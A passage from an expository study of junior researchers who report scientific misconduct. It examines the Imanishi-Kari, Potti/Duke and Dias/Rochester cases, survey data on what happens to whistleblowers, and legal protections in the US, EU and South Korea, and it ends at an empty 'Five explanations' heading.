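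The board cleared Imanishi-Kari of all 19 counts, according to *Imanishi-Kari's Appeal*, a letter by Ehrlich in *The Scientist*. But it called the paper "rife with errors of all sorts" and blamed everyone who had worked on it or read it in draft, including O'Toole. It also accepted that some of the oddities in the records might never be fully explained.

### Could an experiment have settled it?

Imanishi-Kari had long offered to let anyone with doubts repeat the disputed experiments in her laboratory, but as far as the board knew, nobody had accepted. According to MIT Technology Review, Kevles thinks O'Toole should have designed new experiments to test the competing explanations, and he agrees with Baltimore that only further research could resolve her criticism.

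This is fair as far as the biology goes. New experiments could have shown whether the mice produced such antibodies, and the offer should have interested NIH. But the experiments could not have shown whether a particular tape came from 1985, and a fabricated result can turn out to be true. Running them was also a lot to ask of a postdoc near the end of a one-year appointment, who would have needed mice, reagents and probably the cooperation of the person she was questioning.

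### What it cost O'Toole and Imanishi-Kari

O'Toole's appointment was due to end within weeks of her discovery, and American rules against retaliation came later. She was out of research for several years and spent part of that time answering telephones at her brother's moving company. How much of this was due to her report is unclear, because she would have needed a new post that summer anyway. But she would have had to look for one while in dispute with the head of her laboratory and several senior immunologists in the same city. Ten years after her report, a federal board publicly rejected the charges and found parts of her testimony unpersuasive.

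Imanishi-Kari spent those ten years under suspicion, and for the last two she faced a ban on federal funding. She could not cross-examine the witnesses against her until 1995. By then she had to explain why the ink on two tapes from a decade earlier differed, though she could not reasonably have remembered which printer she had used or when somebody had changed a ribbon. Many of the plates from the Secret Service's original ink tests had also broken or faded.

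An earlier hearing would have been fairer to Imanishi-Kari and might have helped O'Toole too. Investigators could have questioned both women about the May 1986 meeting while everyone there still remembered it well. They could also have looked for missing tapes before more of MIT's notebooks disappeared.

Baltimore resigned as president of Rockefeller University in 1991, citing the personal toll of the dispute, according to the publisher's account of Kevles's *The Baltimore Case*. Imanishi-Kari became an associate professor at Tufts after the board cleared her. Goodman's article in *The Scientist*, *Multiple Investigations*, describes the appointment as a rehiring.

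## Duke and Rochester: what students knew and their universities did not use

In spring 2008 Bradford Perez, a medical student at Duke University in North Carolina, told several deans that the cancer laboratory where he was spending a research year used invalid methods. The deans sent him to a senior colleague of the man he was criticising, whereas scientists had at least examined O'Toole's concerns about the *Cell* paper. Duke kept using the laboratory's results to choose chemotherapy for patients until 2010.

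### Choosing a drug from a tumour's genes

Anil Potti headed the laboratory, and the senior colleague was his mentor, Joseph Nevins. In 2006 they published a method in *Nature Medicine* for predicting which drug would work against a patient's cancer. The method used cell lines, which are cancer cells kept growing in laboratories, whose response to each drug was known. Software compared the activity of thousands of genes in the lines that a drug killed and the lines that resisted it, to find a pattern that distinguished them. A doctor could then look for the same pattern in a patient's tumour. Duke began clinical trials of these predictors in 2007.

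Perez joined in late August 2007 on a fellowship from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of research. For his first paper he applied existing predictors to lung tumours and compared men with women. He noticed that Potti did not want to describe the analysis in detail, but trusted him because Potti had done this kind of work before.

Reviewers at the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* then complained that nobody could reproduce the work because the manuscript lacked the predictors, the software and any instructions. Three statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang, had already reported in November 2007 that they could not reproduce the 2006 results. *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (2015), an investigation by the cancer research newsletter The Cancer Letter, points out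 that Perez was better placed than the statisticians because he could go into the laboratory and check.

### What Perez found

Perez set out his findings in a three-page document headed "Research Concerns", which the newsletter printed in full as *The Med Student's Memo* (2015). He objected mainly to how the laboratory tested its predictors.

A model nearly always does well on the samples used to build it, so researchers commonly test it by cross-validation. They leave some samples out, build the model from the rest, and check whether it correctly classifies the ones left out. They then repeat this with different samples left out. The test is fair only if the samples left out had no influence on the model.

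According to Perez, the laboratory broke this rule by picking the genes before it set any samples aside. Suppose none of 10,000 genes has anything to do with the drug. If researchers keep every gene that differs between the two groups at a significance level of 0.001, about ten will pass by chance. The researchers chose those ten using all the samples, including the ones later used for testing, so the model will classify the test samples well too. Perez wrote that a predictor built this way could be more than 90% accurate on random data.

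The laboratory also deleted samples that the model got wrong. For a radiation predictor, it divided 59 cell lines into sensitive and resistant halves, then kept only those that fitted best in cross-validation, dropping more than half of the 59. Random guessing would classify about 30 of the 59 correctly, and deleting the other 29 would make its accuracy appear perfect. Perez checked older drug predictors and found that the laboratory had sometimes removed almost half of their samples too.

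He had other evidence that something was wrong:

- Different versions of the laboratory's software gave drastically different results for the same predictors, though his colleagues had told him that they gave almost the same ones.
- An old and a new predictor for the same drug sometimes hardly agreed with each other.
- For a set of predictors of tumour biology, nobody could know whether the laboratory had labelled the two groups correctly or the wrong way round.
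- The data that supposedly validated earlier predictors were mostly unavailable, incomplete or "even misrepresented".

Potti answered the first objection by saying that a biased method did no harm if the predictor then passed a strong test on independent samples. He was right in principle, because a fair test exposes a bad predictor regardless of how it was built. But Perez found that many of the predictors had never been tested this way. When Perez said so, Potti replied that the method itself had already been validated.

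An outsider could have suspected some of this, but Gary Rosner, a biostatistician at Johns Hopkins, told The Cancer Letter that nobody could have detected the removal of samples if the laboratory did not release them. Perez could compare the original list of cell lines with the one in the figure. He did not see anyone invent data, and his memo does not accuse anyone of doing so. He asked the laboratory to stop all analysis until someone independent had tested each predictor with data obtained directly from the original sources, not from the researchers.

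### How Duke answered him

Perez wrote to a colleague on 2 March that Potti felt personally insulted when people did not believe in his work. Potti was pressing Perez to resubmit the paper, or else wanted to send it to a less demanding journal. Perez suggested inviting a biostatistician to a meeting.

On 27 March Perez spoke to Caroline Haynes, an associate dean. The next day another associate dean, Phil Goodman, advised him to see Nevins, who would want to know "if there is some research misconduct going on in his labs". Goodman said he would not come along because Nevins was a personal friend. When Perez proposed writing an email instead, Goodman told him to bring a letter, apologise to Nevins and read it aloud.

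Nevins had a lot to lose. Gunsalus, a research integrity specialist, notes in The Cancer Letter's *Misconduct Expert Dissects Duke Scandal* that Nevins had co-authored the work, co-invented it, and co-founded a company to sell it. Duke held shares in the company, had filed patents, and had made an advertisement featuring Potti.

Perez met Nevins on 31 March and described the meeting to Goodman in an email that evening. Nevins had said the problem fell somewhere on a range from sloppy research or a difference of opinion to research fraud. Perez was applying to HHMI for another year of funding and had written a letter explaining why he wanted to leave the laboratory. Nevins asked him not to send it. Nevins thought HHMI would not fund the extra year anyway, and that the letter would in effect start an internal investigation at Duke. Perez thought Nevins wanted to avoid an investigation, but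 it seemed fair to him to let Nevins deal with the matter first.

The newsletter's word "silenced" is therefore a little too simple. Perez agreed to withhold the letter, and on 1 April he wrote that he did not think a formal investigation was necessary yet. But he also wrote that he had to get out of the situation for his health, and he had just heard that complaining might end his funding. A student in that position isn't a good judge of whether a university should investigate, and the deans did not have to leave the decision to him.

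Nevins and Potti replied on 16 April in *Nevins and Potti Respond To Perez's Questions and Worries*. They conceded that two of their datasets contained duplicated samples. In one, for the drug adriamycin, removing the duplicates lowered the predictor's accuracy from 81% to 76%, which they thought left the conclusion intact. They promised to recheck every dataset they had posted, but denied having misrepresented anything and called many of the other points "judgment calls".

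The recalculation shows why Perez had wanted data from the original sources. Nevins and Potti removed duplicates from the file they already had. If someone had changed the record of which patients responded to the drug, the new figure would have been wrong too, and only a comparison with the hospital's own file could have revealed the change.

On 22 April Edward Buckley, the interim vice dean for medical education, sent HHMI a package of letters and told the funder that there had been "no allegations of scientific misconduct" and that everyone had parted amicably. Perez's short letter in the package said only that the work did not meet his standards and that people at Duke were evaluating his concerns. The Cancer Letter comments that without the analysis he sounded like an overconfident young man. Buckley's statement may have been literally true, since Perez had not formally accused anybody,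 but he did write in the memo that the laboratory had misrepresented validation data.

The deans also knew that Perez was not the only critic. On 10 April Sally Kornbluth, the vice dean for research, had emailed colleagues a link about the statisticians' letter in *Nature Medicine*. An insider and a group of outsiders had raised doubts about the same laboratory within six months. It is unclear how the administrators responded. They planned to meet in April, but according to the newsletter, nobody outside knows whether they did. The newsletter's *Duke Scandal Timeline*, however, says that they met about Potti in October 2008.

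Perez had already asked Potti to take his name off the laboratory's papers. By his own count, he gave up seven months of work, a merit award for a poster at a major cancer conference, and authorship of at least four manuscripts. He spent an extra year in medical school on another project and expected to find it harder to train in radiation oncology. By 2015 he was a resident at Duke. He told the newsletter that staying had been his best opportunity, and Duke said it had supported him throughout.

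### Two more years of trials

In October 2009, eighteen months after Perez left, Baggerly and Coombes published a paper warning that the trials might be harming patients. Duke suspended the three trials and asked two outside experts to review the science. According to The Cancer Letter, Nevins could decide which criticisms and documents the experts received. Duke restarted the trials in January 2010.

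In July 2010 the newsletter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar. More than 30 statisticians had also signed a letter raising concerns about the research. Duke stopped the trials again, this time for good, and Potti resigned in November.

The BMJ reports that the trials were not suspended until July 2010, but Gunsalus dates a suspension and an outside review to 2008. The newsletter's timeline is more likely to be right, because it interviewed Nevins and Potti about the dispute and published reports in October 2009.

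Nevins later testified that when he reviewed the data in 2010, he needed less than an hour to find "abundantly clear" manipulation. This is the best evidence that a proper check in 2008 would have found it, at least in the datasets already in use. Gunsalus writes that nobody at Duke looked at the data Perez questioned. This is slightly overstated, since Nevins and Potti had corrected two files, but nobody without a stake in the outcome examined the data.

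The Cancer Letter quotes Coombes as saying that the changes were always to the records of which patients had responded to treatment, and always made the predictions look better. Perez had not discovered this, but the comparison he asked for would have exposed it. The Office of Research Integrity eventually found that Potti had committed misconduct, which he neither admitted nor denied.

### What the delay meant for patients

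The three trials enrolled 117 patients, some of them before Perez wrote his memo. Their consent forms stated that in early studies the predictor had seemed to pick an effective drug with about 80% accuracy. The patients therefore decided whether to take part based on a false figure, and Duke already had a written warning about it when the patients who enrolled after April 2008 joined.

It is harder to establish whether the trials also damaged anyone's health. Patients and families sued in 2011, alleging that the trials had exposed patients to unnecessary and harmful chemotherapy. Duke replied that every patient had received standard treatment and that no one could show a different treatment would have changed the outcome. The parties settled out of court with no admission of guilt. A useless predictor would have amounted to choosing at random between accepted drugs, but one with reversed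 labels could have steered patients towards the worse drug. Gunsalus describes all the patients as having advanced cancer, against which any treatment might have failed, but the timeline lists a trial for early-stage breast cancer, where a wrong choice could matter more.

### What became public in 2015

After the trials ended, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, examined what had gone wrong. Duke officials told its committee that members of the laboratory had come forward only after the university opened its investigation. They also said they had contacted 162 co-authors of Potti's 40 papers and that none had raised a concern before then. The committee concluded in 2012 that co-authors needed to take more responsibility.

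Perez was not among the 162, because he had taken his name off the papers. The statement about co-authors was correct, but the survey left out the one person known to have refused authorship because of the methods.

The statement about members of the laboratory was not accurate. The memo and the emails emerged in the patients' lawsuit, and the newsletter published them in January 2015. In an email dated 5 October 2010, more than two months before the committee first met, Kornbluth discussed whether "the Perez stuff" justified a charge against Nevins. Duke acknowledged that it would have handled many things differently with more complete information, but did not answer the newsletter's specific questions.

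### Room-temperature superconductivity at Rochester

Perez wrote down what he knew and took it to his deans. At the University of Rochester in New York, graduate students also had doubts about their supervisor, but investigators did not interview them in any of three successive inquiries.

Ranga Dias joined Rochester in 2017 as an assistant professor and studied superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. The known ones work only in the cold. In 2015 a German group reported one that worked at −70 °C, unusually warm for a superconductor. One that worked at room temperature without enormous pressure could be very useful.

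Dias and his colleagues made two such claims in *Nature*. In 2020 they reported that a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen superconducted at room temperature, but only at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. In March 2023 they reported that a compound of lutetium, hydrogen and nitrogen superconducted at up to 21 °C and about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure. Dias presented the second result to a packed room in Las Vegas, according to Scientific American.

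The evidence for a superconductivity claim is mostly a set of curves. One plots a tiny sample's electrical resistance against temperature, and a sharp fall to zero suggests superconductivity. A reader cannot tell from the printed curve which sample it came from or what someone did to the data afterwards, but a student who was at the instrument may know both.

Dias's students were not always present for the measurements. *Nature*'s news team, which is separate from the journal's editors, interviewed them for an article in March 2024. According to Inside Higher Ed's summary of the findings, the students had repeatedly raised concerns about the research, although Dias shut them out of key parts of it, and university officials gave those concerns little attention. For the first paper, the students had only Dias's word about the key data, according to *Superconductivity researcher found to have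 committed misconduct* (2024). Stapel's students were in a similar position, since they worked on the design and analysis but did not see the data collected.

### Three inquiries that cleared him

Rochester opened three investigations into the 2020 paper, and all of them cleared Dias. Investigators never interviewed the sceptical graduate students, according to *Nature*'s reporting. *Nature* still retracted the paper in 2022.

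Students who had not taken the key measurements could still have told investigators which experiments they had seen, which samples existed and what Dias had said about the rest. If nobody in the laboratory had watched the decisive measurement, investigators would have had reason to ask for the original instrument files and to establish when and where Dias had made them.

Such a request exposed problems with a paper in another journal, *Physical Review Letters*, by Dias and Ashkan Salamat, a physicist who worked with him. Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct* reports that four investigators examined the paper and that Salamat supplied what he presented as the raw data. All four found that it did not match the published figures, which they could establish without a witness. Two of them wrote of "apparent data fabrication" and an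 attempt to hide it, and the journal thought Salamat seemed to be deliberately obstructing the investigation. Salamat did not respond to requests for comment, and Dias denied any misconduct.

### The students ask for a retraction

Rochester finally interviewed the students in summer 2023. In August it removed Dias from his laboratory and barred him from supervising graduate students. A fuller investigation followed, and the students say its investigators interviewed them too.

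Sources disagree about why the university acted, but each points to a cause outside it. Inside Higher Ed connects the summer review with another of the group's papers, which was then under review for retraction. The Hindu writes that the university opened its official investigation after a retraction. Monroe County Supreme Court's *Notice of Entry* (2024) contains a judge's decision in a case that Dias brought. According to the decision, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded his research, told Rochester in March 2023 about complaints against him and directed it to investigate. The court's account is the most reliable on the formal investigation, though the possible retraction may well have prompted the summer interviews.

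In September 2023, eight of the lutetium paper's co-authors asked *Nature* to retract it. Some were Dias's former graduate students, and students had organised the request. The eight wrote that they had raised concerns before publication, according to a column in Jewish World Review. So the students had already tried what research ethics guides usually recommend, speaking to the people responsible for the paper.

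By September, Dias no longer supervised the students, so he had less power over their degrees than when he was preparing the paper. That may help explain why they acted then. This is an inference, and the students also had other reasons. In May, a Chinese team had failed to find superconductivity in the same compound, and *Nature*'s editors had already opened a review of the paper. One of the experts on that review reported that Dias had not given clear and timely answers.

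*Nature* might have retracted the paper even without the letter, but the letter weakened a common defence. As with Stapel and Hwang, people could blame a failed replication on the other laboratory's lack of skill, but that is much harder to argue when people who worked on the original experiment want the paper withdrawn. *Nature* retracted it on 7 November, and this was Dias's third retraction, according to Science News' *A controversial room-temperature superconductor result has now been retracted*.

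### The fourth investigation and the end of Dias's employment

Rochester brought in three outside scientists for the full investigation. They spent ten months on 16 allegations and found plagiarism, fabrication and falsification connected with four papers, including both in *Nature*, according to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Superconductivity Physicist's Lawsuit Against University*, which quotes *Nature*'s news team. Nature's *how a physicist faked his blockbuster superconductivity claims* says their 124-page report showed that Dias deliberately misled his co-authors as well as the journals.

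Unlike the first three investigations, the fourth had outside experts, followed a funder's instruction, took ten months, and included interviews with the students. We can't say how much of the result came from the interviews alone. But interviews take little effort, and an inquiry that omits them can miss a discrepancy that any lab member could point out.

Dias went to court in December 2023 and again in 2024 to block the university from acting against him. He argued that the investigators were biased and had conflicts of interest, and that taking his students away before the investigation ended showed Rochester had already decided he was guilty. Losing his students was hard on Dias if he was innocent, but it meant they did not have to give evidence about someone who still controlled their degrees. On 19 April 2024 the judge dismissed the case as premature because the university had not yet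 decided on a penalty. He did not rule on whether the investigators were biased.

Dias's lawsuit made the misconduct report public. Universities usually keep such reports confidential, but Rochester filed this one as a court exhibit. Dias's lawyers tried to seal his filings and failed. McGoron (2025), in *Ranga Dias Lawsuit Files*, describes paying the county clerk $40 for the papers and posting them online, including Dias's several responses to the report.

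By the time the judge ruled, Rochester's provost had recommended dismissing Dias. A faculty committee, the president and possibly the trustees still had to consider the recommendation. In November 2024 the university confirmed that it no longer employed him (Garisto, 2024, *Superconductivity researcher who committed misconduct exits university*).

Both universities could have used the students' evidence much earlier. Duke received it in writing and let Nevins treat it as a difference of opinion, much as senior people at Tilburg had failed to pursue earlier warnings about Stapel. Duke needed only to give the memo and the original data to a statistician with no stake in the company. Rochester passed up three opportunities to ask Dias's students what they had measured.

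## How often juniors report, what it costs them, and what protects them

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens when a junior lab member reports misconduct, because ruined careers attract more attention than uneventful ones. Few counts exist and most are old, but they correct some of the impressions left by the famous cases.

In 2006, ORI officials told Science that postdocs and graduate students bring an estimated third to half of the cases in basic research. The estimate is now twenty years old, but it is plausible because few cases start without an informant. Pascal (2006), then ORI's director, wrote that institutions and ORI rarely identify possible misconduct on their own.

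The estimate doesn't show how likely a student who sees fraud is to report it. Suppose 1,000 students and postdocs see signs of fabrication in a year and 20 of them report it. If professors and outside readers report another 20 cases, juniors account for half of all cases, even though 98% of the juniors who saw signs of it kept quiet.

The number of people involved is small. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) opened 49 new cases in 1995, a record at the time, according to its *Annual Report 1995* (1996). A third to a half of those would be 16 to 25 cases, although that estimate came a decade later and leaves out clinical research. ORI received 244 possible allegations that year, but many fell outside its remit or gave too little information to pursue.

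### The survey of 68 whistleblowers

Most figures on what happens to these whistleblowers come from the Research Triangle Institute's *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (1995), a survey that the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) commissioned. The institute mailed a questionnaire and reported on 68 whistleblowers from ORI's closed cases. ORI had expected 100 to 135 people to be eligible, according to an earlier issue of its *ORI Newsletter*. If that was right, about half to two-thirds of them took part.

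According to a summary in the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (1995), about 47 of the 68 (69%) reported at least one negative outcome, such as ostracism, counter-allegations, less research money, or delays to their manuscripts and grant applications. About 17 (25%) reported serious harm, which meant losing a position or failing to get tenure, a promotion or a raise because of the report. Kalichman puts serious harm at about 10%, but his examples are dismissal and loss of support, so he may have used a narrower definition.

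About 62% of the respondents called the overall effect on their lives neutral, 28% negative and 10% mixed. Only 31% had escaped harm, so at least another 31% had suffered some harm and still called the overall effect neutral. When the institute asked whether they would report misconduct again, 68% said yes, 12% said probably, 10% were unsure and 10% said no. Even among those who had suffered severe harm, more than half would report again.

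These answers are more encouraging than the stories of Ryu or the Wisconsin students. But whistleblowers suffered harm whether or not the institution upheld their allegation, and some of it came after the case ended. They blamed the most serious harm mainly on institutional officials, the people the rules rely on to protect them.

### Why the survey says little about students

ORI's summaries do not separate students and postdocs from professors, and the harms they list apply better to established scientists. A doctoral student has no tenure to lose and rarely chairs a conference session. Goldman kept the Wisconsin students' salaries going except for a two-week gap, and they were not refused promotions. On this scale they might have counted as mildly harmed, although three of the six left without a doctorate.

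The survey also missed many people who had raised concerns. According to a later study for the Office of Research Integrity, which drew on the same kind of files, institutions had to report investigations but usually did not have to report inquiries that went no further. A student whose complaint a dean dismissed in a week would probably not appear in the files. Perez would not have appeared in 2008, because Duke did not treat his memo as an allegation. The survey also missed people who saw fraud and never mentioned it.

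Someone who had left science may also have been harder to find. Those who replied gave their own explanations for what had happened to them, which an outsider could not check. A postdoc whose contract ends after she complains may reasonably suspect revenge, but many contracts end anyway. To measure the effect of reporting, researchers would need to compare her with a colleague who saw the same data and kept quiet, and the 1995 survey included nobody suitable for that comparison.

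The later study does offer a comparison, though with people whom a colleague had accused of misconduct and whose institution had not confirmed it. The institute surveyed this group, and 54 replied. The Office of Research Integrity reports that 60% had suffered some harm and 17% severe harm. These figures differ from the whistleblowers' by eight or nine percentage points, and the institute generally ignored differences of less than ten. About 39% of the accused thought the allegation had damaged their careers overall, and 78% said it had harmed their mental health. They named complainants as the most frequent source of harm, but institutional officials as the main source of severe harm.

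People who are wrongly accused therefore seem to fare about as badly as whistleblowers. This is a good reason for universities to keep allegations confidential, but handling allegations faster would also help both groups.

### Why newer figures are scarce

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) planned to interview whistleblowers and finish by 2009, according to its *Evaluating the Impact on Whistleblowers Who Report Research Misconduct*. ORI proposed asking research integrity officers instead, explaining that its confidentiality rules prevented it from releasing whistleblowers' names. Greene, Bonito and colleagues (2011) interviewed 102 of these officers for *Whistleblowers in Research Misconduct Cases*.

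Officers can describe what complainants asked about, but they often lose touch with them. Of 63 officers who discussed a resolved case, 15 gave reasons for having had no contact with the complainant afterwards, so this study can't show what became of a student's career.

The secrecy that protects whistleblowers also makes it hard to find out whether the protection works. Byrn, Redman and Merz wrote in *A pilot study of universities' willingness to solicit whistleblowers for participation* that more than two decades had passed since the only interview study of academic whistleblowers. To test a way of reaching whistleblowers, they asked officials at 25 American institutions with large NIH funding whether they would forward a letter from researchers to people who had complained. Only 41% of the officials replied, though those who did were willing to forward it.

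### American protections

The 2024 HHS misconduct rule gives institutions a broad duty to protect good-faith complainants from retaliation, but only in research funded by the Public Health Service. A student who thinks the university has failed in this duty also needs somewhere to complain.

ORI's 1995 guidelines describe how an institution could handle a retaliation complaint. An institution that followed them reported the complaint to ORI within ten working days and let the whistleblower ask for interim protection. It then offered either an investigation by a panel of at least three people without conflicts of interest or binding arbitration, and aimed to finish within 180 days. The definitions in *Handling Misconduct*, ORI's online text of the guidelines, cover a person's enrolment and degree as well as employment, so they could apply to a professor who blocked a student's thesis in retaliation.

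The guidelines had two large weaknesses. Institutions did not have to adopt them, and ORI did not review whether an institution that broadly followed them had reached the right decision. A student with a complaint against a dean might have had to accept the judgement of a panel from the dean's own university.

According to *Whistleblower Protection Information*, a page by the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), a separate federal law protects employees of organisations that hold HHS grants if they report specific wrongdoing to the OIG or another authorised recipient. HHS OIG (2017) gives termination as its example of a prohibited employment action. This law suits a technician or postdoc whom the university fires, but it is less clear that it helps a student on a fellowship, who may not be an employee, or a student whose supervisor stops answering emails.

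The False Claims Act works differently, because it can pay the whistleblower. A private person who knows of fraud against the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to Kalichman. In 1995 Pamela Berge won such a case against the University of Alabama at Birmingham. She said four scientists there had presented her dissertation research as their own, though two university inquiries had found no misconduct. The jury put the false claim at $550,000, which the law tripled to $1.65 million, so her share could have reached $495,000. She also won $265,000 in damages from the scientists. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 1997.

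Even a successful lawsuit may not restore a career. Carolyn Phinney, a research psychologist, won more than $1.2 million in a case about plagiarism and retaliation at the University of Michigan. Yet Hoke reports in *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be 'Ethical Resisters' To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences* that she had post-traumatic stress disorder and was unemployed. Some people who had studied whistleblowing told Hoke that the National Academy's "unmistakable obligation to act" was facile or even irresponsible advice for beginners.

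Lawsuits are also slow. *Whistleblowing and research integrity* (Devine and Reaves, 2016) describes the case of Janet Chandler, who directed a study of treatment for pregnant heroin addicts in Chicago and complained that it reported data for "ghost subjects". She lost her job in 1995, and the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour eight years later, in 2003, which is long enough to complete a doctorate. Devine and Reaves, who both worked for an organisation that supports whistleblowers, conclude that legal protection is valuable but not enough without allies among scientists, officials, legislators and the press.

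### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive fits a junior researcher's situation better. It covers trainees, volunteers and former staff as well as employees. It forbids employers to retaliate by giving a bad reference or refusing to renew a temporary contract, and in court the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason. But it only protects reports of breaches of EU law in areas such as public health, product safety and the EU's own finances. A report of invented data about schoolchildren and chocolate would not normally qualify, except perhaps if EU money had paid for the study.

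The Netherlands put the directive into law in 2023 and went beyond it by protecting reports of serious abuses that affect the public interest. A fraud as large as Stapel's might count as such an abuse, but a student with one suspicious dataset would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied.

South Korea passed a general whistleblower law in 2011, six years after Ryu wrote to MBC. It protects people who report breaches of particular statutes, on matters such as health, safety and the environment, so reporting a false figure in a journal does not automatically qualify. In 2007, the government had asked institutions to protect informants, as part of its research ethics guidelines. But Ryu said in 2014 that junior researchers had no formal channel for reporting, which suggests he did not think the guidelines had created a usable one.

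### Losses that nobody inflicts on purpose

All these laws forbid punishing the whistleblower, but much of what juniors lose does not come from punishment. John Dahlberg of ORI told Science that whistleblowers often lose time and prestige, and that other scientists may trust their papers less. All three can happen even when everyone at the university behaves well.

Suppose a fourth-year student correctly reports her supervisor. The university rightly stops the supervisor's grant, and her project loses its funding. Her thesis committee can't properly pass two of her chapters, because they depend on samples nobody can trust. She has to apply for postdocs without a reference from the person who knows her work best. She can't sue anyone for this, because nobody has treated her unlawfully.

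References are a particular problem for students who report a supervisor. A student can sometimes prove that a former supervisor retaliated by writing an unfair letter, but it is much harder to prove that he would have written a warmer one, or called a friend about a job, if she had kept quiet. If a university has found him guilty of fraud, his reference is worth little anyway.

In 1995 the Commission on Research Integrity, which advised the American government, defined a set of rights for whistleblowers. The Office of Research Integrity's *Responsible Whistleblowing* describes a duty on institutions to provide "appropriate and timely relief" for the consequences of actual or threatened reprisals. This proposal goes further than forbidding reprisals, but because the relief is limited to their consequences, it would not clearly have covered the student's lost chapters.

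### Money, supervisors, laboratories and anonymity

Temporary funding is the simplest remedy, and in its 2007 policy the Wisconsin college promises to try to find it. A student who has to start a new project needs the funding until that project is finished, though universities may think of it as covering only the investigation. If the new project takes three years, six months of salary mostly postpones the decision to leave. A guarantee of several years would cost a university a lot per student, but judging by ORI's case numbers, it would seldom have to pay.

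After the Stapel case, Tilburg began requiring at least two supervisors for each PhD student. A second supervisor who reads drafts and sees data can advise the student early and later write a reference. This works only if the second supervisor does not depend on the first. Nevins, a senior scientist who knew Potti's laboratory well, would have been a poor choice for Perez because he had co-authored the disputed work.

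Moving a student to another laboratory protects her from the person she reported, but she can keep her research only if the new group can use it. Amy Hubert could continue hers in Wisconsin because her results were sound and another group in her department studied the same worm. A university could help by having someone independent check early which of a student's own data are reliable. This might stop a new supervisor from distrusting good data because they came from the reported person's laboratory, though it would not make bad data usable.

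Few people report anonymously, although doing so seems to avoid most of these problems. About 8% of the 986 allegations that reached ORI by letter or telephone from 1993 to 1997 were anonymous. Only 4% of the 357 cases that ORI and its predecessor opened between May 1989 and the end of 1997 came from anonymous complainants. The periods differ, but the figures suggest that an anonymous allegation is less likely than a named one to become a case.

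One likely reason is that investigators cannot easily ask follow-up questions of someone they can't identify. A deeper difficulty for juniors is that their best evidence often reveals who they are. Padilla's most important point was that he had never done an experiment in Goodwin's application, and nobody else could have said that. The Korean scientists who posted on BRIC could stay anonymous because they relied on published images, which people outside the lab could also examine.

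A confidential channel, in which one independent official knows the whistleblower's name, is usually a better compromise. The three researchers at Tilburg gave their names to the university but have kept them out of the press for years. Such a channel depends on an official whom students dare to approach, and the three at Tilburg did not dare to approach the rector until Zeelenberg had gone to him.

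### How to report and keep a career

In 1998, C. K. Gunsalus, the research integrity specialist who later criticised Duke, published what is probably the best-known advice on reporting misconduct. She tells people to first consider that they may be wrong, and so to ask questions before making charges. She also advises them to work out which documents support the concern and where those documents are, to separate professional concerns from personal grievances, and to decide what they want to happen.

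She then recommends discussing the matter with someone trustworthy, listening to the answer, and getting a second opinion. She advises anyone who still wants to report to look for others who share the concern, read the institution's procedure, and find the right office. After reporting, they should keep notes, keep asking questions, and be patient.

Most of this advice would have helped in the cases above. O'Toole might have learned that the strange mouse in Reis's notebook had an innocent explanation. The Wisconsin students did much of what she recommends, and Culbertson took them seriously at once. Their later difficulties show that preparation makes a report more credible but does little to help a student whose project has failed.

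A student who follows the advice to ask questions risks not being treated as having made an allegation. Perez raised his points as concerns, and a vice dean then told his funder that there had been no allegation of misconduct. Asking questions is still the right way to start, but a student who gets no proper answer should at some point write to the integrity officer, say that the letter is an allegation, and keep a copy.

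Kalichman adds that once people have made an allegation, it is not their job to investigate further. This is sensible when the institution investigates, since an amateur can alert the suspect or damage evidence. But the Wisconsin students' public records request turned up more false data after they had reported Goodwin, and Culbertson knew what they were testing and why.

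## Which kind of access made insiders decisive

Junior researchers raised suspicions in all six cases, but they had seen very different things. Some got action within two weeks, and others waited more than two years. Stapel has two rows because an earlier group at Tilburg had raised concerns about him without success.

| Case | What the junior person saw | Who or what could confirm it | Whom they told | Time until action | Result |
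|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stapel, the three researchers | Near-perfect results, wrong ages, an alpha of 0.45 | Each other, by recalculating | Head of department, who told the rector | About two weeks to suspension | Stapel confessed; fraud in 55 publications |
| Stapel, the earlier Tilburg reporters | Irregularities in his datasets | Two professors who had noticed similar signs | Faculty administrators or psychology staff | None | The fraud continued |
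| Hwang | A success rate that the remaining staff could not explain | Kim Seon-jong; DNA tests | *PD Notebook* | Six months to a university investigation | Both *Science* papers retracted |
| Goodwin | An experiment Padilla had never done; relabelled images | The other students | Goodwin, then the head of department | Two months to her resignation | Guilty plea and ORI findings |
| Imanishi-Kari | Notebook pages that seemed to contradict a paper | Reis; other notebooks | Immunologists at Tufts and MIT | Weeks to the first reviews, ten years to the last | Errors in the paper; fraud charges rejected |
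| Potti | Deleted samples and biased tests | A statistician with the original data | Deans, then Nevins | Over two years until the trials ended | ORI found misconduct |
| Dias | Gaps in what they had been able to watch | Each other; instrument files | People responsible for the paper, later investigators and *Nature* | No effect on three inquiries; weeks after the 2023 interviews | Investigators found fabrication |

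### Noticing, proving and getting someone to act

Exposing a fraud involves noticing that something is odd, proving that honest error cannot explain it, and getting someone with authority to act. One person rarely does all three. Ryu noticed that Hwang's success rate made no sense, but the proof came from DNA tests that the university ran only under pressure from a television programme and dozens of anonymous scientists.

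O'Toole noticed real errors and eventually got Congress, the Secret Service and ORI to act, but the attempt to prove fraud failed. Perez, by contrast, could show that Potti's method was biased. Any independent statistician could have checked this from his memo, but nobody with authority arranged it.

How fast a university acted seems to have depended largely on which senior person heard the report first. Zeelenberg was working with Stapel, and Culbertson admired Goodwin, but both passed the report on rather than trying to settle the matter alone. The Duke deans sent Perez to Nevins, who had co-authored the disputed work and then judged the complaint himself.

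### Five explanations

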